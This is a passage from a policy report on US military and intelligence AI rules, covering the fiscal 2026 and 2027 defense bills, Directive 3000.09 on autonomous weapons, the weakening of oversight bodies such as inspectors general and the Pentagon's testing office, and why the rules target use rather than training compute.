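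The statement is also narrower than the rescinded item in the 2024 Framework, which covered actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as those critical to carrying it out. Suppose an AI system's analysis of radar data indicated that 200 missiles were on their way, and the president ordered a response. If officers launched it by hand, people would have carried out the decision, even though it was based on a warning that nobody had time to check.

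The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would turn part of this policy into a prohibition. Liang reports that it would forbid using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting. As Liang describes it, the launch ban would not prevent AI from producing the warning in the example above.

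### The fiscal 2026 act

The Senate passed the act on December 17, 2025, a week after the House (Everstine, *Senate Sends NDAA To Trump's Desk*). Trump signed it the next day. Three weeks later, Hegseth issued his AI strategy, which created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can't waive the duties in this act, but it might be able to waive some of the detailed rules the Pentagon writes to carry them out.

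**Planning for more advanced AI.** Section 1535 has the most ambitious subject. It created the AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. By January 31, 2027, it must send Congress:

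- a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing such systems and reducing their risks;
- a forecast of how the most advanced models will develop, including technologies that could lead to AGI;
- an analysis of what would happen to military operations if the Pentagon put these systems into its networks;
- a strategy with safeguards to keep people making the appropriate decisions and to prevent misuse;
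- an assessment of what adversaries are doing and how to counter it.

Congress gave the committee no staff or budget and only required it to meet once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it might meet just three or four times before the report is due. They worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who could produce an acceptable report while leaving the hardest disagreements for later. But few people in the Pentagon have more authority than the two chairs, so the committee could get a lot done if they took an interest.

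The committee continues until December 31, 2027, but Congress gave it no major task for the 11 months after the report. Lawmakers would have to use letters and hearings to make sure the Pentagon acts on the report. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, began this oversight in March 2026 by asking Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days.

**Assessing models.** Congress came closer to setting a standard in section 1533. The CDAO must lead a team that writes one method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. The method must cover performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for judging models the Pentagon might buy, and match the level of assessment to the risk of the intended use.

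This would help address the lack of responsible-AI requirements that GAO found in some projects. But the CDAO, which must do the work, is short of responsible-AI staff. Congress also set no minimum level of performance, which makes sense because the law covers both office chatbots and targeting software, and these need very different error limits. Without a minimum, however, the Pentagon could meet the deadline with a method that almost every model passes.

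The Pentagon has until June 1, 2027, to finish the method and until January 1, 2028, to assess its major AI systems with it. The second deadline is more than two years after Trump signed the law. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, so many of the models that staff were using when the act passed will probably be replaced before that deadline.

The definition of a major system excludes systems with fewer than 500 Pentagon users a year. It also excludes systems that the Pentagon uses only for research, development or testing and has not put into operation. Basumallik and colleagues argue that these may include some of the most powerful and consequential systems, and find it unclear whether the team's method applies to them.

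The number of users is a poor measure of risk for military AI. A model that helps 40 officers choose targets would not need an assessment, although its mistakes could kill people, while a chatbot that 50,000 people use to draft emails would need one by 2028. AI can also reduce the number of people needed for a job, as Maven did for targeting in the Army's demonstration, and this can push a system below the user limit. Congress could solve this by also requiring assessments for any system that influences decisions on the use of force.

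The exclusion for research is easier to defend, since engineers need to test ideas that don't work yet. But an experimental AI agent with internet access can do damage even if no one has put it into operation.

**Security.** Section 1513 is the provision most directly aimed at companies. It requires the Pentagon to write a framework for protecting AI systems against spies inside the supplier, tampering, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in a model's training data. The Pentagon must then change its purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that the protections bind contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. A supplier might therefore have to secure a model well before the military uses it.

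Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing down AI, but did not say how much delay would be too much. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favor speed because of the priorities in Hegseth's strategy. That is plausible, but the department may weaken security less than other safeguards, since commanders have their own reasons to fear a model that an enemy has tampered with.

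**Foreign models.** The act also bans certain foreign AI products, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. This is the easiest of these provisions to verify, because an auditor can check a network for banned products without judging how well they work. But the ban is based on where a model comes from, so it doesn't cover unreliable American models.

### Did the Pentagon meet the deadlines?

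| Deadline | Duty | Public status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | Set up the AI Futures Steering Committee | No public sign of it by June 30 |
| April 1, 2026 | Set up a task force on "sandboxes", isolated systems where staff can try out AI (section 1534) | Unclear |
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team on model assessment | Unclear |
| June 16, 2026 | Update Congress on the security framework | Unclear |
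| August 1, 2026 | Brief Congress on the sandbox task force's goals | Unclear |
| January 31, 2027 | Send Congress the Steering Committee's report | Not yet due |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the method for assessing models | Not yet due |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems | Not yet due |

The public record doesn't establish whether the Pentagon met or missed any of the five deadlines that have passed. This is partly because Congress did not require the Pentagon to announce the Steering Committee to anyone, and the updates on the other projects go to the defense committees. Congress did require a briefing on the model-assessment team within 30 days of each major milestone, starting with the team's creation. If the Pentagon set up the team on time, the committees should have heard about it by the beginning of July 2026.

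### The bills for fiscal 2027

The House and Senate committees both want to put more rules on autonomous weapons into law, but the Senate text is much more detailed. The House text would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09. The new policy would have to keep human commanders responsible for the use of force and include procedures for identifying who authorized, supervised and could end an attack. The House committee would also require guidelines for software that influences decisions on force, such as a model that proposes targets.

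The Senate committee would put the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and add requirements for what a system must allow people to do. As Liang describes them, a covered system would need:

- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor it;
- a way to intervene or stop the system, and a fail-safe that gives people manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
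- compliance with the law of war, treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The record-keeping requirement could matter most after a mistake. If a drone hit an apartment block, investigators could check what the drone had detected and why it had classified the building as a target. The bill would also create a central record of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Recording near misses is useful because they are usually more common than accidents and can expose a fault before it kills anyone.

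The Senate text would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law and set criteria for testing them. It would give much of the responsibility to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office faces a proposed budget cut, so Congress would also have to fund the office.

According to NOTUS, the bill would also forbid the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. The rule on planning could cover decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. But the bill does not define appropriate human judgment, so it is unclear whether an officer who spends a minute on each target would satisfy the rule.

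Liang reports that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee's text mostly follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it. The text also takes substantial parts from the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

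None of this was law in early December 2026. The Senate committee approved its bill 18 to 9 in June (Breaking Defense, 2026). On July 14, Senate Democrats protesting the war with Iran blocked the bill from reaching the floor (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The motion to take it up got 50 votes to 46 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026) but needed 60.

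The House passed its own defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. It also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a disputed voter identification bill, before sending the package to the Senate (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Legislators often attach unrelated measures to bills that have to pass, and these can endanger AI provisions that both parties accept.

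On November 30, Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) still listed the defense bill as unfinished, with less than three weeks of scheduled sessions left. That is late but not unusual, since the Senate passed the previous year's act on December 17. If the outgoing Congress doesn't finish, the bills expire in early January and the next Congress must start again. The Senate's AI provisions could return in a new bill, because they came largely from Democrats and have already won Republican support in committee.

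### Should Congress write Directive 3000.09 into law?

The main argument for a statute is that Pentagon leaders can rewrite the directive whenever they like. Trump has already ordered a rewrite without saying which protections must stay. Under a statute, a president who wanted to end senior review would have to persuade Congress first, mostly in public. Michael Horowitz, who isn't very worried about the rewrite, told NOTUS that a law on the human role in decisions to use force is "a great example of a place where Congress could make a difference".

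Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that AI is changing so fast that a new policy could be out of date six months later. Adversaries would also keep changing their weapons while the Pentagon waited for Congress to amend the law. For example, a statute requiring that an operator be able to stop a weapon at any time might rule out a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio link.

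Rounds is probably right about technical details, but the directive's history suggests its main principles go out of date slowly. In 2023, after more than a decade of rapid progress in AI, the Pentagon kept the standard of human judgment and the two senior reviews. Horowitz said the current version was written to adapt to new technology. But the wording that lasts longest is also the vaguest, and if Congress wrote "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law without defining it, the phrase would restrict the Pentagon very little.

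Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could keep a statute flexible by writing all or part of the directive into law but letting the Pentagon waive some of it when necessary. The Senate text does not directly address the directive's existing waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether that waiver would survive. Congress should settle this before passing the bill, because commanders facing a sudden threat need to know whether they can lawfully move faster.

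Their other suggestion is a sunset clause that would end the provisions after one or two years unless Congress renewed them. This would make lawmakers review the rules and hear about any problems they had caused. A sunset clause suits the defense bill because Congress takes up the bill every year. But the protections would also disappear if Congress failed to act, and the fight over the fiscal 2027 bill shows how easily an unrelated dispute can cause delay.

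It would be better for Congress to make a few basic duties permanent and let the detailed ones expire. The permanent duties could include realistic testing, naming a commander responsible for each use of force, and getting approval from senior officials for the riskiest weapons. Technical requirements, such as the exact records a weapon must keep, could expire. Outdated technical rules would then lapse on their own, but a president would still need a new law to remove senior review.

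### What would remain without the executive's own rules?

If a secretary of defense cancelled Directive 3000.09 and the responsible-AI policies, and the president rescinded NSPM-11, the Pentagon would have to brief the defense committees on the change to the directive within 30 days. It would still have to send them yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. But the notices of waivers would stop, because there would be no review to waive.

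Few substantive rules on autonomous weapons would be left in the AI statutes. No NDAA provision now in force requires appropriate human judgment over conventional weapons, or requires senior officials to approve one that picks its own targets before the military builds it. The law of war would still prohibit attacks on civilians, and general defense law would still require operational testing of major weapons programs before full production, though many cheap drone programs might be too small to count as major.

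More requirements would survive for other military AI. The Pentagon would still have to finish its method for assessing models, use it on major systems by January 2028 and write security rules for contractors. It still couldn't use the banned foreign products. But officials could set low standards, and the model assessment team ends in 2030. These duties apply to the Pentagon, so they would not replace rules withdrawn at an independent agency such as the CIA.

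The existing statutes are therefore a weak fallback for limiting the use of force and a somewhat better one for regulating how software is bought and tested. Congress could respond to a withdrawal by refusing to fund a weapon or passing the Senate committee's text, but a president could veto either bill, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses. In the meantime, the Pentagon could keep developing the weapon unless an existing law or a lack of money stopped it.

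## Who checks that the rules are kept?

Several overseers check whether national-security agencies follow AI rules. Most can read classified records, but few can order an agency to change what it does. Since January 2025, President Trump and Secretary Hegseth have weakened several of these overseers by dismissing officials and cutting posts.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can compel | Public record on AI |
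|---|---|---|---|
| Agency AI and civil-liberties officers | Their own agency's systems | Little; they mainly advise its leaders | Compliance plans; few published findings |
| Inspectors general | Nearly all of the agency's records | Documents, but not changes | The Pentagon's 2024 evaluation of AI policy |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Test plans and data for weapons on its list | Adequate test plans for major programs | A joint AI publication with other offices |
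| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most Pentagon records, much less on intelligence | Records, but not changes | Audits of responsible AI and AI purchases |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified counterterrorism records | Little; it recommends | No AI review among its 2026 announcements |
| Congressional committees | Classified reports and briefings | Testimony and documents; changes only through laws and funding | Reporting duties, letters and hearings |
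| Courts | Evidence in the cases before them | Changes, if someone can sue | The Anthropic rulings |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever they work on | Nothing | No known complaint |

### Officials inside the agencies

OMB's rules still require the Pentagon to have a chief AI officer, and a statute requires the Pentagon, the CIA and several other agencies to have privacy and civil liberties officers. Under the 2024 Framework, a chief AI officer could stop an agency from using an untested high-impact system by refusing a waiver. That power ended when Trump rescinded the Framework. In the public text of NSPM-11, the White House makes commanders and agency heads accountable for civil liberties but gives no task to the chief AI officers or the privacy and civil liberties officers. These officers can still object to a project, but they usually have to take the objection to the superior who wants the project.

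Inspectors general are more independent. They choose most of their own subjects, have a legal right to their agency's records and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The secretary of defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining some matters, such as operational plans and intelligence, but Congress must be told within 30 days.

On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. That September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight officials who had sued, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. Inspectors general now have good reason to fear dismissal if they investigate a project that the White House favors.

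Whistleblowers depend on inspectors general. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back for several weeks. Trump fired that inspector general in 2020.

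The law covers serious problems and violations in classified intelligence work, but not disagreements about policy. In 2025 an analyst could have pointed out that the agency had not written a risk assessment the Framework required. Today an analyst would have to show that using an untested model is itself a serious problem, and the agency could more easily dismiss that claim as a difference of opinion.

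### Fewer people to test weapons

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. The director can hold up a weapon in ways few other overseers can. A major weapons program can't start operational testing until the director approves the test plan, or go into full production until the director reports on the results.

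On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. He also ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office later recovered to 45 posts. It lost fewer people than posts because some posts were vacant. Before the order, it had 82 civilians and 12 military staff, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*.

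The recovery was uneven. The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 30, 2026) shows that by January 2026 the cyber team had nine posts, down from ten before the order, while the land-warfare team had five, down from 19. The office also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, where work on AI would naturally have fit.

The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the removed programs had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that the rest no longer needed oversight. The workload still grew, from about two programs per authorized civilian post to nearly four.

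GAO concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. That gap is serious for autonomous weapons because an enemy will try to jam or deceive them. Staff also lost access to contractor-managed test data for about two months, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). They also had less access to the secure rooms needed for classified work.

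Weapons that the Pentagon develops through its fast-track process get the least oversight. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programs, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Its staff warned that the military services could use the fast track to avoid tests required by law. Many AI-enabled weapons could be developed this way because their makers want to field them quickly. Directive 3000.09 would still require tests of an autonomous weapon, but the service that wanted the weapon might be the only one judging the results.

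Hegseth argued that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. In November 2025 he said he wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He has a point about delay, since troops can also die while waiting for better equipment. GAO has found that major programs were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable version, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. But one of GAO's remedies was to involve testers earlier, which is harder with fewer testers. GAO found a higher risk of hidden faults but did not identify a case in which a faulty weapon had reached troops.

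The public can now see less of the office's work. By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter. Readers had used them to learn which major weapons had failed their tests. DOT&E's *Publications* still lists an AI publication that the office wrote with the CDAO and others.

### GAO and the committees

GAO has told the public more about military AI than most other overseers have, mainly through its audits of responsible AI efforts and AI purchases. It can sue an agency for records, but not for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. GAO can therefore find out much more about the Pentagon's weapons programs than about the CIA's use of language models.

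The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can't make an agency follow its advice. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations on how the military tests weapons. GAO reported that the Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. Members of Congress wrote in a letter that eight months later, the Pentagon and the services had not addressed any of the 13.

Congressional committees have more power because they can subpoena officials, and Congress can refuse to fund a program. But a committee's majority normally controls its subpoenas, so other members can do little more than request information. In their August 12 letter, the members asked Hegseth 26 questions about the testing office and gave the Pentagon two weeks to answer.

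Official requests can also go unmet. In a statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations act, Congress told the testing office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected its work. By May 2026 the office had not done so. Such statements aren't legally binding, though agencies usually follow them. Congress did put one protection into law in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. The members wrote that GAO's findings showed the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement.

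### A privacy board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent, bipartisan body that reviews the government's counterterrorism work. Its members can read classified files, so it would be well placed to check a model that labels people as suspected terrorists. But its mandate would not cover most other military AI, such as software that chooses enemy radars as targets.

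The board should have five members and needs three to conduct business, former member Travis LeBlanc told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers*. In January 2025 Trump dismissed LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and the chair left as planned, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. Without a quorum the board can't open or close projects, according to The Record, but its staff can continue already-approved work.

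In mid-November 2026, Williams was still the only member named in the announcements on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page. The staff have kept working, publishing a largely favorable report on a major surveillance program and another that found the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor. But if an intelligence agency began using a new model to choose people for surveillance, the board could not open a new project to investigate it.

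LeBlanc and Felten sued, and a district judge ordered their reinstatement in May 2025. An appeals court suspended the order on July 1, then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on a similar dismissal at the Federal Trade Commission (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the president could dismiss the trade commissioner without cause (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). That makes a win for the board's former members unlikely, though in November their supporters, including James (2026) in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, were still urging the appeals court to protect the board.

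Even a win would probably not restore the quorum. Felten's term had expired, and the law let him stay on only until January 29, 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until 2028, so his return would give the board two members. It would still need Trump to nominate a third member and the Senate to confirm them.

### Why outsiders can rarely enforce the rules

Suppose an intelligence agency's model wrongly flags a permanent resident as an arms smuggler, and the agency starts reading her messages. She would face three obstacles in court.

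Classification would probably keep a person from finding out that the government had collected her communications. Section 702 is a law that lets the National Security Agency collect foreigners' communications, including those with Americans, without individual warrants. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says in Techdirt's *Odni stories* that people whose communications are collected under this law have very few ways of learning about it. Prosecutors would have to notify her if they used such evidence against her, but most people under surveillance never face a trial.

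Secrecy also hides how well judges supervise the agencies. A special court reviews the rules for Section 702 surveillance, usually once a year, and can refuse to approve them. It renewed its approval in March 2026, but in late November the government still had not released the ruling. The release was 72 days overdue and the privacy group EPIC had sued to obtain it, according to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the judges considered AI.

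Even if the woman learned that the agency had never tested the model, she could not sue the agency for violating NSPM-11, because the memorandum's closing clause gives outsiders no enforceable rights. She could still argue that the surveillance violated a statute or the Constitution, but no statute gives her a right to have the model tested. EPIC called the memorandum's commitment to constitutional rights "lip service", and the closing clause leaves enforcement of that commitment to the officials who made it.

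She would also need standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged Section 702. The Supreme Court rejected their case 5 to 4 because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. People who suspect they are under surveillance therefore need evidence of it to sue, but the government keeps that evidence secret.

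AI suppliers are in a much better position to challenge the government in court than the people its AI is used on. Anthropic knew exactly what the Pentagon had done to it, could show lost business, and had statutes and the First Amendment to rely on.

### Do cleared overseers see more than a regulator could?

Supporters of internal oversight can reply that a civilian regulator would see far less than an inspector general does. An inspector general can read a classified model's test results, examine the targets it proposed and question the officers who approved them. A California official enforcing the state's AI law can fine a company but can't inspect a classified Pentagon network. An overseer can have both access to secrets and the power to block a program, as the Section 702 court does, but that court covers only one kind of surveillance.

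The DoD Inspector General's 2024 evaluation of the CDAO is a useful test of this argument. The evaluators found that the directive on the office's role was overdue, and learned why by interviewing officials and reading internal drafts, which an outside regulator might not have been able to do. However, they did not need access to military secrets to notice that the directive was missing. That access would have mattered more for the review of AI purchases and development that they postponed.

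The evaluators also had to rely on cooperation, since they could only keep their recommendation on the directive open and ask for a reply by February 13, 2025. Trump dismissed the inspector general three weeks before that date. The Pentagon eventually issued the directive. The evaluation may have helped, though the CDAO was already working on the directive. Inspectors may have examined particular AI systems in classified reports, but the public can't check whether they did or whether anyone fixed any problems they found.

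## Why do the rules govern use and not training or computing power?

No public national-security rule now in force limits how much computing power goes into a model or requires permission to train one. Besides the rules on use, several set duties for buying AI systems and some set duties for developing them. But the development duties mostly depend on how the government plans to use the system.

### What each rule applies to

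| Instrument | Use | Purchase | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 (rescinded) | Agencies must manage the risks of their AI | A working group must recommend better purchasing rules | Agencies that release models trained largely on biological or chemical data must follow safety guidance where feasible |
| 2024 Framework (rescinded) | Prohibited uses and minimum safeguards | The supplier must describe its data if the agency can't inspect them | Departments must have policies on training data |
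| NSPM-11 | AI must be reliable and controllable | No supplier may be able to disable a system | Agencies may not develop AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance |
| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders must use weapons as approved | Lawyers must review each weapon | Design standards, tests and, for some weapons, senior review |
| Pentagon responsible-AI policies | Staff must be able to switch systems off | "Any lawful use" clause | Staff must be able to audit methods and data |
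| Fiscal 2026 NDAA | The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems | Guidelines for judging new models | Security rules for contractors that develop AI |

None of these six sets a compute threshold or requires an official to approve a training run. NSM-25, the Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), defined frontier models by their performance. The White House's 2024 Framework covered AI that agencies "developed, used, or procured", but required safeguards "before using" a high-impact system. An agency could therefore have finished training such a system before writing a risk assessment.

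Directive 3000.09 comes closest to a rule on training, because it requires three officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development. For smaller programs, the Department of Defense defines formal development as starting after the preliminary design review. An Army laboratory could train the targeting model for a new munition before then. If the officials refused approval, the Army could not develop the munition further, but it would still have the model.

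In the fiscal 2026 NDAA, Congress also told the Pentagon to create a process for approving AI projects. Basumallik and colleagues describe the process as covering "use cases for AI models", so officials would approve a model's use rather than its training. A classified annex or an unpublished contract could contain a stricter rule, but none appears in the public texts.

### The reporting rule that Trump revoked

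The federal government did once have a rule based on training compute, the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110. According to the text in the Federal Register, companies above the threshold of 10^26 operations had to report:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and how they protected them;
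- the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, finding ways to attack software, or copying itself.

The threshold was a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone with a computing cluster above a certain size also had to report its location and capacity. The cutoff was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so the training would take longer. From the cluster reports, the government would have known where large training runs could take place, even if a company failed to report one.

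The order required companies to file reports but not to get permission, so a company could file and carry on training. The thresholds were also provisional. Biden told the commerce secretary to define new ones in consultation with the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence, and to keep updating them.

The reporting paragraphs contain no exemption for classified work. Biden did exempt national security systems from the order's testing guidelines, so the omission may have been deliberate. A defense contractor training a large enough model would apparently have had to report it, but an agency training its own model probably would not, because the duty applied to "companies".

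In June 2026 Trump took a different approach in Executive Order 14409, which covers voluntary early review of frontier models. According to the text in the Federal Register, the National Security Agency selects the models by their "advanced cyber capabilities", not by training compute. The order rules out "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

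The review may be less voluntary in practice. The White House finished the details in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in mid-October which models they covered, and called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company might therefore hesitate to refuse a request. But both the review and the suspension concern who gets access to a model, and neither requires a company to tell the government before it starts training.

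### Why the rules stop short of training

The simplest explanation is that agencies mostly buy models that other organizations have trained, and a buyer usually encounters a model only after its training. Biden wrote in NSM-25 that the latest shift in AI had "occurred mostly outside of Government", and in NSPM-11 Trump told agencies to start with commercial or open-source AI. Another reason is legal. A memorandum to agencies does not bind companies directly, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to make them report.

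This is a good explanation for the lack of a rule on commercial models, but it doesn't explain why there is none on models the government trains itself, which both presidents allowed for. Trump let agencies develop AI internally when a commercial product would not suit the mission. Biden told the Energy Department to start a pilot project on "frontier AI-scale training" that drew on separate AI systems and data sources. Neither president required special approval or reporting for the training.

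The rules' legal background also helps explain their focus on use. Weapons lawyers ask whether the military can use a weapon lawfully, and privacy law mostly concerns what the government collects about people and what it does with that information. Neither field gives lawyers much reason to count the computing operations used in training. But some security policies apply before anything is used. The government's policy on research with dangerous pathogens covers the research itself, since a laboratory accident could start an outbreak. Biden cited that policy in NSM-25 as a basis for guidance on computer-based biology, so his officials had a precedent for regulating development.

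Another reason is that one model can do both harmless and dangerous work. If the Pentagon uses the same model to answer payroll questions and analyze intercepts, strict rules for every use would waste effort on the payroll copy. In section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act, Congress told the Pentagon to match the level of assessment to the risk of the "ultimate use case". That is sensible for errors that depend on the job, but less suitable for a fault in the model itself, such as a hidden instruction that an attacker planted in the training data, because every copy would have the same fault.

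The government may also not want to limit or reveal its own capacity, though the public texts support this only indirectly. NSPM-11 sets the goal of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage", and a cap on training could slow progress toward it. A list of classified data centers and their computing power would also be valuable to a foreign spy, but the government could keep the list classified, so secrecy is a poor reason not to have one. Under NSPM-12, agencies already send inventories of their national security systems to the director of the National Security Agency, who could receive reports on large training runs in the same way.

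Finally, in NSPM-11 Trump treats computing power only as something agencies need more of. The roadmap he ordered is supposed to give them "adequate access to advanced computing resources". But a government can want more computing power and still set a threshold, as Biden did when he encouraged companies to build data centers while his reporting rule was in force.

Purchasing habits and limited legal authority therefore best explain the missing rules on commercial models. The president has all the authority he needs over models the government trains itself, but officials may have expected such training to be too rare to need a rule.

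### One model at four stages

Suppose a contractor trains a language model for US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's operations in cyberspace. The model will find weaknesses in an enemy's networks and write software to exploit them. It has 10^12 active parameters, and the contractor trains it on 5 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 operations

This is three times the threshold in Biden's revoked order and in California's law. The table compares the contractor's duties with those of a commercial developer that trains a model of the same size, has more than $500 million in annual revenue, and sells in California and Europe.

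| Stage | Contractor, under national-security rules | Commercial developer | Either company, under the revoked order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | No AI-specific notice or approval | Notify the European Commission once it knows the model will cross the EU threshold | Report the planned training and its security |
| During training | Security terms in the contract | Publish and follow a safety framework; protect whistleblowers | Keep the reports up to date |
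| Internal use | No required assessment | Send California summaries of catastrophic risks; report serious incidents | Report test results and the security of the weights |
| Fielding or release | General duties on testing and control; legal review if the model counts as a weapon | Publish a report on the model; evaluate it and reduce systemic risks under EU law | Continue reporting |

Before training, the contractor has to follow the ordinary rules for handling classified information, and Cyber Command can put any condition in the contract. But no AI rule requires Cyber Command to set conditions or requires anyone outside the project to approve it. NSPM-11 prohibits developing AI for certain purposes, but attacking an enemy's network is not one of them.

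The most relevant law during training is section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act, which requires the Pentagon to write security rules for contractors that develop AI. It is unclear whether those rules exist yet. If they do, they might require a contractor to guard the model's weights against theft, but not necessarily to pause training partway through to test what the model can do.

The contractor's engineers would then test the model, perhaps on a copy of an enemy's network. The assessment duty in section 1533 doesn't apply at this stage, because Congress exempted systems that the Pentagon uses only for research and testing.

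When Cyber Command fields the model, NSPM-11 requires the model to be reliable and controllable, but the detailed policy on those requirements is still missing. Directive 3000.09 would not apply because it excludes cyber capabilities. Section 1533 might not require an assessment, because a specialist cyber team might have too few users.

Some checks outside the AI rules would remain. Under section 396 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon must send the defense committees the results of its legal reviews of cyber weapons every quarter, and must normally notify them within 48 hours of using such a weapon. The reviews assess whether a weapon complies with international law, which is a separate question from how often the model attacks the wrong computer.

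The 2024 Framework's high-impact list included "operating or deploying" malicious software that dangerously rewrites its own code, so at this last stage Cyber Command would also have needed a risk assessment and realistic tests before using the model that way. But that wording would not have covered the months in which the contractor trained the model.

California law might still require a large contractor to have a general safety framework, subject to exceptions for federal contracts and lawful federal activity. A specialist firm with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt from most of the law's duties anyway.

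### Is use the better thing to regulate?

Regulating use lets officials test a model for the job it will do. They can't test a model before it is trained, and a test of general ability may miss what matters in a particular mission. For example, a model might write excellent attack software and still confuse a military network with a hospital's.

Training compute is also becoming a weaker guide to what a model can do. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it reported performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 model on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek built R1 on a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for that training, about a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. R1 also works through a problem at length before it answers, and that computation doesn't count as training.

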